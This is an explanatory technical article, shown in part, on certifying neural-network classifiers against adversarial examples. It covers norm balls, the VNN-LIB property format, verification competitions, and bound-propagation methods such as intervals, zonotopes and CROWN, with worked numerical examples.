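# Tools that certify AI models against adversarial examples: methods, scale and use in standards

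## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, can alter a machine-learning model's output. The subject grew out of research on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such pictures "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model's output wrong.

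In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved a photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. No viewer can see the difference. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the classifier's label changed from "panda", at 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", at 99.3%.

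Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. Changing every value by ε in the most damaging direction shifts the total by ε × m × n. The shift is therefore greater for images with more pixels, even though each value still changes by only ε. With 150,000 input values, weights of about 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the total shifts by 10.5, which can easily be enough to change the predicted class.

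Random noise almost never lines up this way. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a small network still classified 51% correctly. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Testing a model on noisy inputs therefore reveals very little about its worst case.

### Why surviving attacks proves little

An attack is a program that searches the permitted changes for one that makes the model fail. Finding one proves that the model is not robust to those changes, but finding none does not prove that it is, because the search may have been too weak. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) notes that a good score against AutoAttack, the standard suite of four attacks, can reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the evaluation gives no way to tell which. An attack can therefore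 only put an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful change.

Defences without certificates have often failed against stronger attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on an effect that hid adversarial examples from attacks without removing them. A more recent defence had 62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced that to 11% with a tailored attack. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, reduced another defence's accuracy under attack from 58.61% to 29.52% on the same dataset.

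A network can withstand a strong attack and still have an adversarial example within the permitted range. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SoundnessBench* by training 26 networks with 206 planted adversarial examples that common attacks miss. They discarded any planted example that a stronger attack could find, so the benchmark can't show how often attacks fail on ordinary networks.

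Zhang and colleagues list three approaches to robustness as exceptions to the many defences that have been broken: training on adversarial examples, certification, and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input. Of the three, only certification and randomized smoothing give a guarantee.

### Scores, margins and the perturbation ball

A classifier assigns a score to every class and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is that class's score minus the second-highest score. If a picture scores 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "truck", the margin is 1.5. An attacker who wants a different label has to reduce the margin for "cat" to zero.

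The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs that the attacker may use. For an input x and a radius ε, it contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one input value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x′. The same change can have very different sizes under the two norms. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 is a change of about 0.008 in ℓ∞ and about 0.43 in ℓ2.

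A certificate with radius ε at x guarantees that the model gives the same output for every x′ in the ball of radius ε around x. For a classifier, this means that the class predicted at x has a positive margin over every other class throughout the ball.

The margin at an input x doesn't by itself establish that the prediction stays the same for nearby inputs. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the margin around a CIFAR-10 picture for two networks. A standard network, ResNet-56, has a seemingly large margin of 10.2 at the picture, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The other network has a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change and a certified radius of about 0.24.

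Brau and colleagues also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A model is robust at an input if its output stays the same throughout the ball, and certifiable if someone can establish by computation whether it does. Neither property implies the other. A network may be robust even though nobody has a practical way to prove it. For a simple linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact distance to the point where the output flips, but that distance may be tiny.

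A model's prediction can be certified even if it is wrong, because the calculation does not use the true label. If a model labels a panda "gibbon", a certificate for that picture guarantees that the model will also label every nearby picture "gibbon". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a given radius.

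### What kind of guarantee

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property, such as "the label stays the same within this ball", and returns proved, violated or unknown. A sound verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample, a permitted input that violates it.

Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They replace the worst-case margin, which is hard to compute, with a pessimistic estimate that is never higher than the true value. Suppose the true worst-case margin is 0.4. If the estimate is 0.1, the true margin must also be above zero, so the verifier can issue a certificate. If the estimate is −0.3, the verifier can't issue one, even though the network is robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) reports that such a method misses some robust inputs but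 produces no false certificates. This guarantee is mathematical, and software bugs can still lead to false certificates.

Most work on verifiers concerns ReLU networks. These alternate linear layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs, with a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off, and once the on/off pattern is fixed, the whole network is a linear function. A neuron is unstable if some permitted inputs turn it on and others turn it off. For example, a neuron that receives x − 0.5 is unstable if x can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Thirty unstable neurons allow up to 2³⁰ patterns, more than a billion, which helps explain why exact verification is computationally hard.

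Certificates can also be deterministic or statistical. A deterministic certificate guarantees that the property holds, provided the verifier is sound. A statistical certificate is based on random samples and has a stated chance of error. If that chance is 0.1% for each input, a run over 1,000 inputs will produce at most one false certificate on average. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) justifies accepting this chance on the grounds that deterministic methods do not scale to networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image.

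A pointwise guarantee holds for each certified input, though sometimes only with a stated confidence. A marginal guarantee bounds just the error rate over many inputs. For example, a marginal guarantee that a model misreads at most 5% of road signs could hold even if the model misread every stop sign, as long as stop signs made up no more than 5% of the total.

### The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

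True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and on which it is actually robust. For most networks nobody can compute it exactly, but it has a limit on each side:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A model's robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack, because a correctly classified input with a valid certificate is robust and an input that an attack breaks is not. The remaining inputs have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

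*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports both limits on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks. With an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the best method reached 64.43% certified accuracy and 70.62% accuracy under attack, averaged over six training runs. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, a gap of 6.2 percentage points, or roughly 620 of the 10,000 test images.

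The gap is narrow because De Palma used certified training, which penalises a network's worst-case bounds to make it easier to certify. The same paper compares these networks with others of the same architecture that had only adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image.

| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, first 500 pictures |
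|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Certified | 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |

At 2/255 the adversarially trained network scores higher on unaltered pictures and under attack, and it may well be the more robust of the two. But its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between 1.2% and 73.26%. Someone who needs evidence of robustness would have to choose the other network, whose ordinary accuracy is almost seven percentage points lower.

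Certified accuracy can also be low because of the verifier. Maleki and Adibi tested a handwritten-digit network whose certified accuracy could be at most 48%. Using only a verifier that needs a lot of computation, they certified 22% of inputs. When they ran a faster, looser verifier first and used the slower one only on the remaining inputs, they certified 36% of inputs for the same network. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, just as accuracy under attack also depends on the attack.

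The two limits can be compared only if they come from the same inputs. On TinyImageNet, a larger picture collection, one of De Palma's networks has 32.30% accuracy under attack and 32.6% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack on the same pictures, but here the certified figure covers only the first 500.

### Three routes to a certificate

One method is to run a verifier on a trained network to compute guaranteed limits on the margin over the whole ball. The certificates are deterministic and the network needs no special design, but the computation required rises steeply with the network's size.

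Another method is to build a Lipschitz bound into the network, which limits how much the scores can change per unit of change in the input. Dividing the margin between the top two scores by this bound and a fixed constant gives a certified radius, so a single run of the network is enough to certify an input.

In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an input, and the share of votes for the winning class determines the certified radius. The method works with any classifier, but the certificate is statistical, applies to the voting procedure rather than the original network, and requires many runs per input.

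The choice of method depends partly on the norm. Lipschitz bounds and smoothing work best for ℓ2 changes, as De Palma notes, whereas much of the work on analysing trained networks concerns ℓ∞.

### From 2013 to the present

Brau and colleagues trace the field to two independent discoveries. In 2013, Battista Biggio's group showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers, including neural networks, by solving a minimisation problem. That year, Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, and their paper already contained the idea of a certificate. They calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, could amplify a change, and noted that small enough bounds would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist. AlexNet's bounds were far too large to give this guarantee, as those for its eight main layers multiply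 to roughly 790,000.

Practical methods followed within a few years. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early complete verifier for ReLU networks. Parseval networks, proposed the same year, keep the Lipschitz constant low during training. In 2018 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published an incomplete method that needs less computation. A year later Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the radius that randomized smoothing now uses.

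Developers of verifiers have competed every year since 2020. Eleven teams took part in the latest edition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an answer of "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

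## Stating the property to be certified

To certify that a model is robust, someone first has to choose an input, a norm, a radius and a condition on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the resulting property as a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs of a network f:

for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

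For an image classifier, P(x) holds if x lies in the ball of radius ε around the chosen image, and Q(f(x)) holds if the original class still has the highest score.

Q can constrain a numerical output instead of a class label. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that suggests an acceleration for a car with adaptive cruise control. If the car's speed is between 0 and 50, its speed relative to the car in front between −50 and 50, and the distance between 0 and 150, the suggested acceleration must be between −3 and 1. This property has no central input or radius, because P covers a range of driving situations.

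A weaker condition suits segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, because one wrong pixel in a street scene rarely matters. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) consider the lowest share of correctly labelled pixels that any change within the radius can cause. They also consider the smallest change an attacker needs to push that share below a chosen level.

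The radius depends on the scale of the pixel values. One traffic-sign benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses ℓ∞ radii from 1 to 15, which make sense only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 would let an attacker substitute any picture. The scale also limits how far a pixel can change. With ε = 0.02, a pixel at 0.01 can range only from 0 to 0.03, because pixel values cannot be negative.

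### Why norms are not interchangeable

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change and by how much. In most certificates, it consists only of the norm and the radius. In *Position*, a critique of how researchers present certificates, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) accept that the radius is a reasonable proxy for how noticeable a change is and how much effort it takes the attacker.

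A certificate in one norm also covers some changes in another, but usually far fewer than the numbers suggest. If all n input values change by ε, the squared changes add up to n × ε², so the straight-line distance is √n × ε. For any change to n values, therefore:

ℓ∞ size ≤ ℓ2 size ≤ √n × ℓ∞ size

For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55.4, so covering an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 55.4/255, or about 0.217. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/388, or about 0.66/255. A certificate with that ℓ2 radius therefore does not cover a change of one 8-bit step in every value.

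| Picture | Input values | ℓ2 radius needed to cover ℓ∞ radius 1/255 | ℓ∞ radius that ℓ2 radius 1 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.110 | 9.1/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.217 | 4.6/255 |
| Colour picture, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1.52 | 0.66/255 |

Converting between norms is also wasteful. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.217 around a CIFAR-10 picture includes pictures in which one value has changed by about 55/255 and the rest have not. A network might fail on one of these and still be robust to every ℓ∞ change of 1/255. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate can cover an ℓ2 radius of 1 only if its own radius is 1, which allows every possible picture, so only a classifier that gives every picture the same label could pass.

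The choice of norm should follow from the attack. ℓ∞ suits faint noise across a whole picture, while ℓ2 also lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few places. Some properties restrict which input values can change. In one benchmark for VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, the properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

### The network file and the property file

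A verifier usually takes two files, one for the network and one for the property. The network file is in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open format for moving trained models between machine-learning frameworks. It contains the trained weights, the network's operations (such as convolution and ReLU) and the connections between them.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the certificate applies to the exported ONNX network, which may differ from the original. Mistakes can occur during export or import. For example, *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, part of the documentation for Vanderbilt University's NNV verifier, tells users to specify the order of the input's dimensions (batch, channels, height, width) when they load a network.

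ONNX also has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation described convolution in a single sentence, without a mathematical formula. Demarchi and colleagues limited the first version of their property format to 21 ONNX operators, partly to avoid operators with unclear meanings.

That property format is VNN-LIB. Suppose a small network has two inputs and three class scores, and predicts class 0 at the input (0.50, 0.20). In VNN-LIB 1.0, the question of whether this prediction is robust within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02 looks like this:

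```
(assert (>= X_0 0.48))
(assert (<= X_0 0.52))
(assert (>= X_1 0.18))
(assert (<= X_1 0.22))
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

X stands for the inputs and Y for the outputs, and each operator comes before the two values it compares. The first four lines describe the ball. The last line requires class 1 or class 2 to score at least as high as class 0. An input that meets all five conditions is a counterexample, and the verifier searches for one. It returns "satisfiable" if a counterexample exists, which makes the property false, and "unsatisfiable" if none exists, which proves the property.

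Suppose the three scores are 2 × X_0, X_0 + X_1 and 0.5. At the original input they are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5. Within the ball, class 0 leads class 1 by X_0 − X_1, which is at least 0.48 − 0.22 = 0.26, and leads class 2 by at least 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46. No permitted input meets the last condition, so the answer is "unsatisfiable" and the prediction has a certificate. With a radius of 0.15, the ball would include the input (0.35, 0.35), where classes 0 and 1 tie at 0.7, so the answer would be "satisfiable".

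The user has to negate the property by hand, which is easy to forget. If the last line required the network to predict class 0, the verifier would immediately return "satisfiable", because the original input meets that condition.

These files also become very long. A CIFAR-10 image needs 6,144 lines for its input bounds alone, and every test image needs its own file. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that let a user write the property once and link it to a whole dataset.

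### What VNN-LIB 2.0 added

The five-line example doesn't specify the number or shape of the network's inputs, or whether the numbers are exact or rounded. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four faults in version 1.0: it had no formal syntax, no number types and no formal meaning, and it could describe only a single network with one input and one output.

Because the language had no formal syntax, developers built verifiers that accepted incompatible versions of it. Even the original standard allowed two names for the same value. Counting from zero, the last value in a table of two rows and three columns could be X_1-2, from its row and column, or X_5, from its position in the whole table.

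People who needed properties that the VNN-LIB format could not express had to build them into the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller in which the permitted output depends on the input. VNN-LIB could not relate inputs to outputs, so the benchmark's developers added a connection that copies the inputs to the outputs. Another benchmark, for electricity grids, has sines and cosines inside the network because VNN-LIB had no trigonometric functions.

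*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced version 2.0 in December 2025. This version has a formal grammar and requires the user to declare each network with the type and shape of its inputs and outputs. A query can involve several networks, networks with several inputs or outputs, and values from hidden layers. It can also multiply variables, whereas version 1.0 was limited to linear arithmetic. Users can therefore write an ℓ2 ball directly, which requires a sum of squares.

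Support for several networks is useful even when there is only one to verify. For example, proving that a network's output never falls when an input rises means showing that no two inputs x ≤ x′ give f(x) > f(x′), so the query has to apply the same network twice. Under version 1.0, users merged two copies into one ONNX file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. In version 2.0 they can declare the network twice and mark the copies as equal, and the verifier can then reuse the bounds from one copy for the other.

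Number types address the problem of rounding. Many verifiers calculate as if a network used exact real numbers, although deployed networks round their results. Roy and colleagues allow these verifiers, but the user has to choose the type "real" explicitly, which means accepting that rounding may make the answer unsound.

Version 2.0 doesn't fix ONNX's lack of a formal definition. Roy and colleagues define a query's meaning in terms of what the network computes, and leave the definition of that computation to each ONNX version. A working group began defining a safety-related subset of ONNX in 2024 but had announced no release date by 2026.

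Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification, and that four of the six in the extended track had only a version 2.0 specification. Some verifiers still fell back on version 1.0 for features they did not support.

### Encoding changes other than pixel noise

A verifier needs only a network and limits on its inputs, so a user can describe a more realistic change by adding a network that produces it, called a generator, in front of the classifier. The generator takes a picture and a few control values and produces an altered picture, which the classifier labels. The verifier treats the two as a single network, with limits on the control values instead of the pixels.

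For example, suppose a generator adds the same number z to every pixel, with z between −0.1 and 0.1. Each pixel can change by about 25 steps out of 255, but all of them change by the same amount. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains all these pictures and many others, such as the one in which each pixel moves in its most damaging direction. A classifier may therefore be robust to the brightness change even if it is not robust over the whole ball.

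In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) used generators that had learned distribution shifts from data. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the inputs a model meets in use and those it trained on. In the competition's dist-shift benchmark, the generator slants handwritten digits. The network that combines the generator and the classifier has 792 inputs, eight more than the 784 pixels in a digit. The verifier has to prove that the classifier correctly labels every picture the generator can produce from a given digit within a ball of control values.

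The cGAN benchmark is named after conditional generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make pictures that fit a given condition. In this benchmark, the condition is the distance to a vehicle ahead, which the generator takes as input along with four values that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A counterexample could mean that the second network gave a wrong estimate for an accurate picture, or that the generator produced an inaccurate picture.

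MetaRoom concerns a camera that moves slightly in a room. Its developers used a detailed 3D scan to calculate how the picture changes as the camera moves along one axis or turns around another. They used the lowest and highest values that each pixel reaches as the input limits for a classifier with 20 labels. The limits let every pixel vary independently, so they include many pictures that no camera position would produce. A proof still covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be a picture that the camera could not take.

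α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, settled nearly all of these problems:

| Benchmark | What varies | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dist-shift | Slant of a digit | 72 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| cGAN | Distance and surroundings | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| MetaRoom | Camera position or angle | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |

But the ranges are small, typically 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees in MetaRoom. A camera on a moving robot will shift by far more than that between pictures.

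### Do norm balls describe realistic changes?

Many realistic changes fall far outside the balls that researchers certify. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual norm-based threat models are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting a picture. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel beside an edge white, an ℓ∞ change of 1, while the certified radii for CIFAR-10 are typically 2/255 or 8/255. Fog that brightens every pixel by 0.1 also exceeds both radii. A white sticker of 5 by 5 pixels on a black background changes 75 values by 1, an ℓ2 distance of about 8.7. *Why Neural Network Verification?* cites a 2018 physical attack in which carefully placed stickers caused a classifier to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

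Defenders of norm balls can answer that nobody has a better general definition. Ideally, a property would cover exactly the inputs the network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that this set usually has no precise mathematical description, so researchers approximate it with small regions around known inputs. A failure inside such a region is still informative, because a model that changes its answer when pixel values change by one step has a fault even if no attacker is involved.

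Norm balls also fit some attackers well, such as one who can edit an image file but must avoid notice. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against attackers who stay within the certified radius, but they are concerned about people who read more into it and decide they need no other protection.

A user can also write some of the missing changes as properties. For a sticker in a known place, the property lets the pixels under it take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps the others fixed. Even VNN-LIB 1.0 can express this. Covering every possible position of a 5 by 5 sticker on a CIFAR-10 picture takes 784 queries, each with 75 free values. Whether this is practical depends on computing time and on how precise the verifier's bounds are.

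Weather is harder, because no simple formula describes how snow or fog alters a picture, so a generator has to learn it from examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the generator approach can certify larger sets of changes than earlier methods, but only for classifiers smaller than popular architectures such as ResNet. The certificate also depends on how well the generator has learned. If it has never learned to produce heavy snow, for example, the proof does not cover heavy snow. The same work therefore recommends that people check both the changes the generator produces and the counterexamples the verifier finds.

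## Searching for counterexamples and bounding the outputs

A verifier can often settle a property in two quick steps. It first attacks the network, because a single counterexample disproves the property. If the attack finds none, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. A positive bound proves the property. Otherwise, the verifier has to split the problem into cases, which takes much longer.

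The following network is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). They feed two ReLU neurons, whose outputs h₁ and h₂ determine the margin:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

margin = 3.5 − h₁ − h₂

If both neurons are on, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. None of these can exceed 2, so the lowest margin is 1.5 and the prediction is robust. A large network has far too many on/off patterns to check this way.

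### Attacking with projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts somewhere in the ball and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that harms the network most. If a step leaves the ball, PGD moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. Each step follows this rule:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + η × sign(∇L(x(t))) )

L is a loss, a number that rises as the network gets closer to a wrong answer. Its gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. The sign function keeps only the direction of change, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the step size η. Π projects the result back into the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, it resets any value more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value.

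Goodfellow and colleagues made their panda picture with a single step of size ε. PGD takes repeated steps from random starting points, which makes it much better than a single step at finding adversarial examples, especially in models trained to be robust, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

In the small network, the loss can be h₁ + h₂, since the margin falls as this sum rises. Suppose PGD starts at (0.5, 0.2) with η = 0.25. Both neurons are on and the gradient is (2, 0), so x₁ rises to 0.75 and then to 1. The next step would take x₁ to 1.25, but the projection returns it to 1. The attack ends with a margin of 1.5, the true minimum, without finding a counterexample.

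PGD fails completely if it starts at (−0.5, 0.2) instead. Both neurons are off there, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves, and it returns a margin of 3.5. Attackers therefore restart PGD from many random points.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from about 100,000 random starts around handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. For each picture, the runs ended far apart but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

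PGD takes little compute, because each step needs only one forward run of the network and one backward run to compute the gradient. Twenty restarts of 100 steps take 2,000 forward runs and 2,000 backward runs.

### Interval bounds

To prove a property, a verifier can use bound propagation, which passes guaranteed limits through the network layer by layer. The simplest version gives every neuron an interval. For a weighted sum, the lower limit uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight:

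lower limit = Σ (positive weight × lower end) + Σ (negative weight × upper end) + bias

The upper limit swaps the two ends. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the verifier just applies ReLU to both limits.

In the example, z₁ and z₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2. The interval lower bound on the margin is therefore 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, intervals fail to certify the network, even though its true minimum margin is 1.5.

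The error arises because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, while h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1. The interval calculation combines these two worst cases even though no input produces both.

Such errors multiply in larger networks. Suppose each neuron receives 1,000 inputs with weights of 0.05 or −0.05. The interval of the weighted sum is then 50 times as wide as each input's interval. Three such layers widen it by a factor of up to 125,000, though the ReLUs can reduce this by cutting off part of the intervals. Intervals are still useful because computing them takes little more work than two ordinary runs of the network, and some training methods produce networks on which they work well.

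### Zonotopes

A zonotope accounts for several neurons depending on the same input. It describes a set as a centre plus fixed directions, called generators, each multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1. The verifier in *NNV3* by Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) uses star sets, a more general form that can also include linear constraints linking the weights.

In the example, the input weights e₁ and e₂ are simply the inputs themselves:

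z₁ = e₁ + e₂

z₂ = e₁ − e₂

This is exact, as it is for any linear layer. ReLU is harder, because its graph has a bend. If z lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) lies between the parallel lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 1. A zonotope can represent that strip by following its middle line and adding a new weight for the distance from it:

h₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.5 + 0.5e₃ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₃

h₂ = 0.5z₂ + 0.5 + 0.5e₄ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₄

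The margin is therefore 2.5 − e₁ − 0.5e₃ − 0.5e₄. The weight e₂ has cancelled out, which could not happen with intervals. The margin is lowest, at 0.5, when the other three weights are 1, so the zonotope certifies the prediction.

Each unstable neuron adds a generator, so the description grows as it passes through the network. The strip also includes values that ReLU can't produce. For example, h₁ can be as low as −1 in this zonotope.

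### CROWN and the backward pass

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which also places each unstable neuron between two lines but lets their slopes differ. DeepPoly, which another group developed, is an equivalent method. If the neuron's input z has a lower limit l below zero and an upper limit u above zero, then:

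αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, because this leaves the smallest area between the line and the graph. Stable neurons need no approximation because their output is exactly z if they are always on and exactly 0 if they are always off.

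An earlier method, Fast-Lin, used the same slope for both lines, as the zonotope above does. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN increased the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the larger radius is still less than half of one 8-bit step.

CROWN computes a limit on the margin by starting at the output and working back to the input. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is h ≤ 0.5z + 1. The margin starts as 3.5 − h₁ − h₂. Both neurons have negative coefficients, so a lower limit on the margin needs an upper limit on each neuron:

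margin ≥ 3.5 − (0.5z₁ + 1) − (0.5z₂ + 1) = 1.5 − 0.5z₁ − 0.5z₂

A neuron with a positive coefficient would need its lower line instead. The verifier then replaces z₁ and z₂ with their exact formulas:

margin ≥ 1.5 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) = 1.5 − x₁

Since x₁ is at most 1, the margin is at least 0.5, and CROWN certifies the prediction. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats these two substitutions for each layer, choosing the upper or lower line for each neuron based on the sign of its current coefficient.

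The result is always a linear function of the input, a·x + b. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in a. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length ‖a‖₂ replaces ‖a‖₁. If the example used an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, z₁ and z₂ would range only between about −1.41 and 1.41, the upper line would be 0.5z + 0.71, and the lower bound on the margin would rise to 1.09.

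Replacing the constant 3.5 with other values shows how much each method's imprecision matters:

| Method | Lower limit on the margin | Constant needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 | Above 4 |
| Zonotope or CROWN | 0.5 | Above 3 |
| Exact calculation | 1.5 | Above 2 |

If the constant were 2.5, the network would still be robust, with a true minimum of 0.5. PGD would find no counterexample and CROWN's lower bound would be −0.5, so neither method would prove or disprove the property.

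### Limits for the hidden neurons

The lines for a neuron depend on its limits l and u, so the verifier needs these limits before it can bound the output. To find them, it can treat each hidden neuron as the output and run a backward pass from there. Tighter limits bring the two lines closer together and sometimes show that a neuron is stable.

For example, suppose the network had another neuron with input z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 3.2. Intervals put z₃ between −3.2 and 0.8, which makes the neuron unstable. A backward pass gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 + x₁ ≤ 3, so z₃ is at most −0.2. The neuron is always off, so the verifier can replace its output with exactly 0.

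Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to smooth functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. Between z = 0 and z = 2 the curve bends downwards, so the straight line between its ends, 0.5 + 0.190z, lies below it. Any tangent lies above it, such as 0.731 + 0.197(z − 1), which touches the curve at z = 1. For negative z the curve bends upwards, so the line between its ends lies above it and the tangents lie below. If the range includes both negative and positive z, each line passes through one end of the curve and touches it at another point, which the program finds by binary search. Certifying networks with smooth functions took about 20% longer than certifying ReLU networks.

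### The slopes that α-CROWN optimises

CROWN fixes the slope α of each lower line by a simple rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced α-CROWN, which searches for the slopes that give the best final limit. The slopes made no difference to the lower limit in the example, because both neurons had negative coefficients and the calculation used only upper lines. They matter in a second network, with the same two neurons but this margin:

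margin = 0.5 + h₁ + h₂ − x₁

Here x₁ also reaches the output through a connection that bypasses the ReLUs. Both neurons now have positive coefficients, so the verifier uses their lower lines, α₁z₁ and α₂z₂:

margin ≥ 0.5 + (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂

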